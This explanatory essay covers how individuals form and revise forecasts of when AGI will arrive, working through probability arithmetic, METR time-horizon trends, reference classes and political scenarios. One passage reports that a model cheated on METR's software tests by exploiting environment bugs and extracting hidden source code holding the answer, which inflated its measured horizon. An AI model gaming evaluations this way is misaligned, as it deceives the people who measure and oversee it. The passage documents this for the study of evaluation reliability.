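# How people form and revise their own picture of technological progress and its timing

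## What a personal model of technological progress contains

A personal model of technological progress is one person's connected set of beliefs about what drives a technology, when it will reach given milestones and what will follow. Most people who keep up with a technology have such a model, but few write it down. The most disputed subject at present is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do. AGI forecasts are useful for studying personal models because many people have published theirs with dates and probabilities and have then had to revise them in public.

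Ruth, an invented schoolteacher, says "AGI by 2035" on New Year's Day 2027. At least five beliefs lie behind her forecast. She has a milestone, an event that she would count as AGI. She would admit that it might come earlier or later, so she also has a distribution, a probability for each year. She assumes that certain causes will keep operating, expects certain consequences, and holds all of this with some degree of confidence.

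If a friend presses Ruth for causes, she says that chips will keep improving, that companies will keep buying them, and that no government will step in. Careful forecasters state that last condition openly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and said they were assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition can change a forecaster's overall probability. Suppose Ruth's 50% for 2035 holds only if nobody slows the technology down, that she gives a slowdown one chance in five, and that a slowdown would cut her 50% to 20%. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%, so the date to which she actually gives even odds is later than 2035.

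People's beliefs about the consequences of a milestone are separate from their beliefs about the milestone itself, and often vaguer. On Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' forecasts, the median forecast in October 2026 was that 39.7% of Americans would be in work five years after AGI. The middle half of the probability ran from 17.7% to 55.6%, which covers both a collapse of employment and a moderate fall, and only 28 people had answered. People can also expect large consequences before the milestone is reached. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, experts gave on average a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, although their median date for AGI was a decade later.

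Confidence in a forecast can mean that the distribution is narrow or that new evidence would not easily shift it, and people confuse the two. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved but that they felt somewhat more confident because their methods had improved. This was confidence in the second sense, and it did not last long. The November forecast above relied heavily on one new report and brought their dates forward by years.

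### Median, distribution and hazard

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The probability by a given year is the chance that the event happens in or before that year. The yearly hazard is the chance that the event happens in a particular year, given that it has not happened earlier. If the hazard is h in every year, the chance that the event does not happen within n years is (1 − h)^n, so the probability that it does is 1 − (1 − h)^n.

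Ruth's colleague Henrik also says "AGI by 2035". Both mean before 1 January 2035, and both put the chance at 50%. Ruth thinks that a breakthrough could come at any time, so for each year she gives AGI the same chance of arriving, provided it has not arrived already. Henrik thinks that companies must first build power stations and data centres that will not be ready before 2030.

| | Ruth | Henrik |
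|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard, 2027 to 2029 | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly hazard from 2030 | 8.3% | 11.6% |
| Probability by the start of 2030 | 23% | 7% |
| Probability by the start of 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| Date at which the probability reaches 75% | start of 2043 | 2040 |

Ruth's and Henrik's estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of three. If their school is deciding whether to redesign a three-year course, they will give it quite different advice, which someone who knew only the date they share could not have predicted.

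Ruth's single most likely year, the mode of her distribution, is 2027, eight years before her median. The mode is early because a later year can be the year of arrival only if there was no arrival in any year before it. Real forecasts also have modes well before their medians. Toby Ord, who argues for wide distributions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, describes a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held earlier in 2026. It was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it had a mode of 2028, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050.

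Ord also splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the AI has not arrived by the end of the current term, the chance that it arrives in the next is 35 out of the remaining 72, or about 49%. If it has still not arrived, the chance for the following term is 13 out of 37, or about 35%. This fall in the hazard fits a belief that present methods will either work fairly soon or turn out to lack something, though other beliefs would produce the same shape.

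A quoted median may also leave out the possibility that the event never happens. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's group gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then. This is usually reported as experts expecting AGI in 2050. But multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% in the later 2050s. The calculation is rough because the two figures are medians of separate answers.

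### What counts as arrival

Ruth has not said what she means by AGI, and neither have some professionals. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". The prediction comes without a definition, as *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out, so it is hard to see how anyone could grade it a year later. This matters more than usual because Benaich grades his own predictions. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

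The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is among the most demanding in use. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Lagging in a single occupation or costing too much is therefore enough to delay the date. The panel forecasts when more than half of its own members will agree that such a system exists, which may be later than when it first exists.

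The "weakly general AI" question on Metaculus sets a much lower bar. A single system has to pass a Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. It doesn't have to be useful to an employer. An older copy of the question is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so these tests were once used to define AGI without any qualifier. Metaculus also has a harder question on "general AI", which includes robotic skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the harder definition as too strict, because robotics lags behind, and also too lax, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

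A survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts gives two more definitions. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey appeared in September 2026 but dates from December 2024, and its analysis covers 1,580 respondents.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |
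| General AI, with robotics | Metaculus, October 2026 | 8 November 2030 |
| 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024, in Portfolio | 2042 |
| AGI on the demanding definition | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
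| Automation of every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024, in Portfolio | 2098 |

Weakly general AI is forecast about 23 years earlier than the expert panel's AGI. Ruth's date of 2035 is late for weakly general AI but very early for the panel's AGI.

Definitions do not explain the whole gap. The forecasters are different people, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. The forecasts were also made at different times, but this explains little. In June 2026, soon after the expert survey closed, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was June 2028, still about 22 years earlier than the experts' date. Comparisons within one group better isolate the effect of definitions. The panel's experts put 20 years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI, and Metaculus users put about three years between the events in their two questions.

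The 56-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is stranger, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap also appeared in the 2023 edition of the survey, and 80,000 Hours offered two guesses about why. Respondents may expect people to keep working in a few jobs that machines could do better, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought very hard about the questions. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers do not know the reason either, though they think the wording plays some part. If it does, a person's answer to one phrasing of the question is weak evidence of how they would answer another.

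Other people use "timelines" to mean something else. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists several possible meanings, including the date of a particular capability, the date of some effect on the physical world, and the point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come years before or after AGI as Ruth defines it. Ord thinks that even people who have settled on a definition might have trouble saying in which year their own threshold was crossed.

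### What a personal model is not

A forecast is one output of a personal model. "50% by 2035" may be well or badly judged, but a reader can't tell from it what Ruth would say if a war cut off the supply of chips. Henrik, who bases his forecast on data centres, would push his date back a long way. Ruth also counts on better chips, so she would have to move hers too, though perhaps by less, since the breakthrough she has in mind could still come on existing machines. Someone who had picked up "2035" from a newspaper would have no answer, because they would have a forecast without a model behind it.

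Hopes and fears are attitudes to an outcome, and people can expect an outcome they don't want. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Kokotajlo says that the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) now looks likely to happen in 2027, calls this unfortunate, and adds that he is scared, sad and angry. A rough test for telling a forecast from a hope or fear is whether the person can name evidence that would change the date, because a wish for AGI to come late does not depend on evidence such as the state of chip production.

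Quoting a published model is different from making a personal forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, turns assumptions about computing, research and coding ability into dates for several milestones. The group presents its members' own forecasts separately from the model's output, and had good reason to. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were writing that the original method had "huge weaknesses", one being that nobody knows what length of task an AI must manage before it can replace human programmers. The dates also depend on whose assumptions are used. According to the Longterm Wiki, the group switched the public version from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. A person who cites "the model" is therefore citing dates based on Kokotajlo's assumptions, and may trust those dates more than he does.

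Scenarios cause the same problem, because readers can mistake the date in the story for the forecaster's median. *AI 2027* describes AI development running out of control around 2027, but Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time it appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the writers kept the original date because 2027 was still his mode, or most likely single year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of a later clarification, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* then compared the old modes with newer medians, and so overstated how much the forecasters had lengthened their timelines.

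### Four terms for where a belief comes from

An inside view is an estimate based on the causal details of the specific case. Ruth takes an inside view when she estimates how much computing power companies will buy by 2035 and what they could train with it.

An outside view is an estimate based on how often or how quickly similar things happened in the past. Someone forecasting AI takes an outside view when they ask how long other ambitious research goals took to reach, without considering the details of AI.

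Inside-view and outside-view models can give very different dates. In 2023, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the published forecasts of transformative AI. The inside-view model that its team found most compelling had a median of 2052, while the outside-view model that it rated best had a median later than 2100. Those dates are now of historical interest, but the gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of method.

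An independent impression is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to other people's conclusions. It may take into account other people's reasons for a belief, but not the mere fact that they hold it (MichaelA, 2021, *Independent impressions*).

An all-things-considered view is what a person believes after giving due weight to other people's conclusions. Ruth's own reasoning may point to 2035, but her all-things-considered median may be 2040 because she knows that many people who have studied the question longer expect a later date.

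## From a measured trend to an expected date

Ruth's belief that chips will keep improving comes largely from Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. Ten years later he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says the law has lasted more than 50 years, which is fair only if the law includes the change of rate. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

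Many people learned from Moore's law that they could predict a date by extending a curve. To do this, a person chooses an indicator, such as components per chip, fits a growth rate to its past values, and picks a threshold at which they expect something important to happen. They then assume that the rate will hold until the indicator reaches the threshold, and that reaching it will have the practical effect they expect.

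If the indicator stands at a and doubles every d days, it reaches a threshold b after d × log₂(b/a) days. Being wrong about a or b by a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time, but an error in d changes the whole wait proportionally.

### How well past trends have held

Researchers can test the assumption that a rate will hold by making a forecast as if from a past year and comparing it with what happened. Nagy and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using data on 62 technologies and several formulas. These included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced in *Technological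 Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with how many years ahead the forecast was, typically by 2.5% a year. The logarithmic error itself therefore grew faster at longer horizons.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so checking one against the other is of little use.

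*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the most useful account of the forecast error. It covers 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one, Farmer and Lafond estimated a rate of change from five annual changes in cost and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the starting point forward a year at a time, and produced 6,391 forecasts. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a year of worse-than-expected costs leaves costs higher in every later year than they would otherwise have been.

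For a forecast τ years ahead, fitted to m annual changes, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where the unit is the square of the typical yearly shock. The first τ stands for the shocks still to come. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the rate, a mistake that matters more the further the forecaster carries it. With five years of changes, the typical error is about 1.5 yearly shocks at a distance of one year, 4.5 at five years, 7.7 at ten and 14 at twenty. With 16 years of changes, the ten-year figure falls from 7.7 to 4.3. Farmer and Lafond's real errors grew with distance in much this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

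A person who wants to predict a date can convert these shocks into time. In a typical year, transistor prices strayed from their trend by about six months' worth of progress, the cost of DNA sequencing by about a year's worth, and the price of solar modules by about 18 months' worth. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks in absolute terms.

The record is encouraging, but it covers only technologies that had already shown clear improvement. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not, including nuclear power. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells first flew on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen from $256 to 82 cents, while nuclear electricity had generally become two or three times more expensive. Nobody in 1958 could have used this method to tell which of the two would become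 cheaper. Actual progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond about 11 years, but too few of the series ran long enough to be certain of this.

### A worked example

The AI trend that people now extrapolate most comes from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and record how long successful attempts take. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve to show how its chance of success changes with the time a task takes people. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's original paper, *Measuring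 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

Suppose Ruth uses a working month of 167 hours as her threshold. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 requires 3.8 doublings. How long they take depends on which years of data she fits the trend to. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019.

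She might prefer an AI that succeeds four times out of five. In March 2026, METR tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, 5.8 doublings short of a month. The table uses the same doubling times for this horizon because METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours, at 50% success | From 3.1 hours, at 80% success |
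|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months, January 2027 | 17 months, August 2027 |
| 131 days | 16 months, June 2027 | 25 months, April 2028 |
| 196 days | 24 months, February 2028 | 37 months, April 2029 |

The six dates run from January 2027 to April 2029, although they all come from one organisation's measurements and nobody has yet questioned what they mean. Longer histories gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's data, which would favour the 196-day rate. But they also found that the rates for the technologies they studied were fairly stable over time, and a forecaster who thinks AI development sped up in 2024 has a reason to drop the earlier years.

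Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did a similar calculation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days, which put an 80% horizon of one month four years away, in 2029. His starting point must have been about 25 minutes, since the horizon would double only 8.6 times in four years at that rate. To reach one month by the start of 2028, it would have had to double every 96 days on average, and he gave that about a one in four chance. He was not confident about extrapolating so far, partly because he expected the growth of computing power to slow towards the end of the period.

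### Measurements at the limit of the test

METR warns on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite behind these figures. To locate a model's horizon, testers need tasks it can do and longer ones it can't. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 took people eight hours or more. Only five took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR (2026) confirmed in March that none took more than 30 hours. A strong model's result therefore depended on a handful of tasks, and anyone who extrapolated to 167 hours was estimating a horizon more than five times as long as the longest task.

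Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and he concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. At 131 days per doubling, a model starting at 66 hours reaches a horizon of one working month in about 6 months, while one starting at 5 hours needs about 22 months.

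The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing large conclusions about timelines from 14 samples, and gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. METR still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and this pulled the whole curve down. METR estimates that reasonable alternative curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Even a 35% cut delays Ruth's date by less than three months at the middle rate.

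Cheating by the model can distort a measured horizon even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored runs in which it cheated. By the higher figure, AI had already reached a horizon of one working month, while by the lower one it had made no progress since February. METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of what the model could do.

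In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next set of measurements, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the two faster rates in the table. A working month is 2.1 doublings longer than a 40-hour week, so from Astra's release in September 2026 the trend line reaches Ruth's threshold at 50% success around April 2027. In 2025, Greenblatt expected a two-week horizon around the start of 2028, but at this pace it would arrive about a year earlier.

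### What the threshold means

Suppose an AI does reach a horizon of one month in 2027. METR gives several reasons on its tracker why this would not make it a substitute for an employee. The people METR times have little background on the task, like a new recruit or an outside contractor, so someone who knows the project would need less time. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. METR also wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. A month of Ruth's teaching consists mostly of short tasks, few of which have a result that a computer could score.

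A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who ran the AI twice would therefore still see it fail both times on many tasks.

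In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. He doubts that the benchmark measures anything of substance. The sampling problem casts more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth rate, which would change only if the error varied with task length. If METR's professionals took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same.

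The trend could still differ for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at benchmarks for skills such as driving and operating a computer, some with poorer data than METR's own. The trends were similarly exponential, but the time horizons differed in length, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

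Time horizons differ widely even within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times longer. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and use them to keep improving its work, so an occasional bad decision does little harm.

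Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, found a gap in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures from inside two AI companies to estimate how long a real research task can be for AI to succeed at it 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and unclear instructions, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater. A factor of up to ten might be explained by the fact that people without background knowledge work more slowly. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt had thought that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

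If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it delays the date by about five doublings, or 22 months at the middle rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The horizon grew faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded in March on an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October on 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. The success rate rose even though the tasks were twice as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. The pace on real work therefore seems to depend on how reliable the AI has to be, and Ruth would have to know which jobs can tolerate frequent failure before she could turn either pace into a date.

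Judgement may be harder still for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some open-ended tasks from METR's November tests. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who expects AGI to need good judgement can accept METR's trend in full and still doubt that it has much bearing on when AGI will arrive.

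### Whether the rate will hold

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. An exponential is a reasonable way to describe the past, but the fit can't rule out a later slowdown, since the early part of a levelling curve also looks exponential.

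AI might speed up the trend by doing AI research. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

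The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Spending can't keep accelerating forever, so if it caused the acceleration, the trend should eventually slow. If AI caused the acceleration, better AI could speed up the trend further, and a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time would be too cautious. The AI Futures Model is meant to calculate this feedback, which a simple extrapolation leaves out.

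### How people misjudge exponential growth

People who extrapolate exponential growth by intuition tend to guess far too low. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave participants a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The index was growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which would bring it to roughly 22,000. About 90% of the participants guessed less than half that value, and about two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

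Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for it in surveys of American households. The surveys had asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 and 20% has overlooked that the debt shrinks every month, which makes the true annual rate about 35%. Most respondents gave too low a rate, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts of technology, because the link to borrowing is a correlation and working out the interest on a shrinking debt is a different problem from extending a curve.

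METR usually draws its chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which steady doubling makes a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend straight and exponential trends on linear and logarithmic axes. Participants extended the straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. The logarithmic axis reduced this error, and participants who knew more mathematics also made smaller errors.

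But people find logarithmic charts harder to read. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same death counts on either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those who saw the ordinary axis answered a basic question about the graph correctly, against 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. A reader of METR's chart may thus extend the line to the right date and still have little sense of the quantities. The axis also makes uncertainty look small, because the interval from 5 to 66 hours takes up only a modest part of the height on a scale that runs from seconds to days.

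None of these experiments tested forecasts of AI. If the bias applies to those too, people who follow AI casually will tend to underestimate how far a continuing trend will go, but this has no bearing on whether the trend will continue.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Extrapolating METR's chart already involves an outside view. The main reason to expect the trend to continue is that steady trends in many other technologies did. Those technologies are the comparison class, the set of past cases the forecaster bases the estimate on. Someone who puts AI in a different class can get a very different date.

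One alternative is to treat AI as an ambitious research goal that people have pursued for decades without success. Karnofsky summarised several such estimates in *AI Timelines* in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They concerned transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. One estimate, based only on how long people had tried to build it, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far, gave it an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. A forecaster can hardly bend this method towards a favourite conclusion, because it ignores what AI systems can do. It therefore treats an AI that fails at one-minute tasks the same as one that completes week-long tasks, as long as neither is transformative.

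Past predictions of AI form another reference class. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Anyone who remembers such failures has a reason to expect present forecasts to be too early as well. Karnofsky replies that the peak of the hype lasted only from 1956 to 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions of those years imply. A few forecasts from one small group are weak evidence about people who use other methods and far more data. Even if the comparison is fair, it is only a reason to move an existing date later.

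Others compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories still drew less than 5% of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations. They needed about two more decades to reach half, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it would reach a comparable point around 2060. The comparison is useful for estimating when AI will transform ordinary workplaces, because AI also requires firms to reorganise, but it is a poor guide to when AGI will exist, since the electric motor existed long before most factories used it. Software also spreads without new buildings, except for the data centres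 that run it.

Long-run economic growth gives earlier dates than the record of failed attempts. The world economy's growth rate has risen over many centuries, and one projection in Karnofsky's summary, *Human Trajectory*, extends this pattern to growth of more than 30% a year sometime between 2043 and 2065. A forecaster who accepts the projection should not find an AI-driven boom this century absurd. But the evidence is weaker than the long record suggests, because estimates of output in the distant past are rough, growth has not accelerated in recent decades, and Karnofsky notes that no outside experts had reviewed the projection. The projection is also about the size of the economy, which might grow explosively for some reason other than AGI or stay on its present path for years after AGI.

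Some of these classes can be reconciled because they date different events. A month-long software horizon in 2027, AGI in the 2030s and a transformed economy in the 2060s could all happen. The classes of steadily improving technologies and long-sought research goals conflict more directly when a forecaster uses both to date AGI, and there is no formula for how much weight each deserves. Suppose Ruth estimates a 70% chance of AGI by 2035 from the trend and an 8% chance from the record of unsuccessful attempts. If she gives the trend 60% of the weight, her combined probability is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 8%, or about 45%. With 80% of the weight on the trend it is about 58%, and with 40% it is about 33%.

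## Political events and scenarios in a forecast of technology

The trend lines that Ruth extended to 2027 and beyond already reflect some political effects, though they include no separate allowance for politics. METR's data start in 2019, and since then a pandemic has disrupted the world economy and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Anyone who extends the line assumes that politics will keep helping and hindering AI about as much as before. A forecaster needs to adjust the line only for a departure from that pattern, such as a war over Taiwan or a treaty to halt training.

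Many people adjust their forecasts for political events only vaguely. Ruth might add two years because the world is messy, and that might be right. But when a company then halts its training for a month, she can't tell whether she has already allowed for it. She doesn't have this problem with the slowdown she gave a one-in-five chance, because she treated it as a separate scenario with its own probability, which she can revise.

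### Working out a political branch

Suppose Henrik thinks that an AI able to do most programming jobs has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nothing interrupts the supply of chips. He sees a 25% chance of a disruption, such as a blockade of Taiwan, that would cut this to 15%. Weighting the two cases as Ruth did, he gets an overall probability of 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 15%, or about 41%. The risk of a disruption lowers his forecast by about nine points, which is its probability multiplied by the 35-point drop it would cause. Even if a disruption made the milestone impossible, his overall probability would still be 37.5%. A blockade in 2029 can't delay an AI that arrived in 2028, so his 15% has to include the cases in which the AI comes first.

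This calculation treats a disruption as equally likely whether or not the AI is close. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that AGI would greatly raise the odds of both regulation and war, because people would fear losing their jobs and rival states would fear losing power. Suppose Henrik keeps his average chance of disruption at 25%, but sets it at 40% in the futures where the AI would otherwise arrive by 2030 and at 10% in the rest. A disruption removes 70% of the chance of arrival, so his overall probability of arrival by 2030 becomes 50% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7), or 36%.

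Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Five of the ten are chances of avoiding derailment: 70% for regulation, 90% for delay caused by AI itself, 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for depressions. Together these multiply to 38%. The other five, including a 16% chance that running costs fall far enough, already multiply to about 1%, so politics has little to do with how low the estimate is.

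They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees low odds. The method misleads if the forecaster overlooks alternative routes or estimates each probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. They believe they avoided both errors. The second error is easy to make with political events, which often cause one another. If a war would probably cause a depression, multiplying the general chances of avoiding each counts some of the same bad futures twice.

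Some political events would change who reaches a milestone more than when it is first reached. In the scenario *AI 2027*, export controls and weak state support leave China in mid-2026 with about 12% of the world's computing power for AI and about six months behind the leading American company. Such controls matter a great deal to a forecast of when China will reach a milestone, but much less to a forecast of when anyone will. Governments that fear losing a race can also bring the date forward by paying for data centres or waiving the rules on building them.

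Elections are harder to include in a forecast. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord divided it, put 72% of the probability after the current presidential term, under presidents nobody can yet name. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) gives the Democrats about a 50% chance of holding the presidency from 2029, for lack of better information. That is a sensible starting point, but the election makes no difference to the forecast date unless the forecaster also has a view on which party would do more to slow AI down.

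### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a milestone if some stated condition holds. An unconditional forecast also accounts for cases where the condition fails. Henrik's 50% is conditional on a steady supply of chips, and his 41% is unconditional.

Professional forecasters also confuse forecasts that allow for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, with forecasts that assume none. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear about which kind they were publishing. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be none. They decided that all their future dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which they thought more informative than a guess about how much governments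 would intervene. This suits readers who want to influence policy, because estimating how long a treaty would delay a technology requires knowing when it would arrive without the treaty.

Other readers can easily mistake the conditional median for the forecaster's actual median, which is usually later, as it was for Ruth. If they compare it with a Metaculus forecast, which treats a ban like any other cause of delay, they may see a disagreement where there is none. And if governments did halt AI development in 2028, critics would probably say that the forecast had failed, although it applied only if there was no halt. Forecasters can also use the condition as an excuse, blaming almost any miss on some small delay, unless they have said in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

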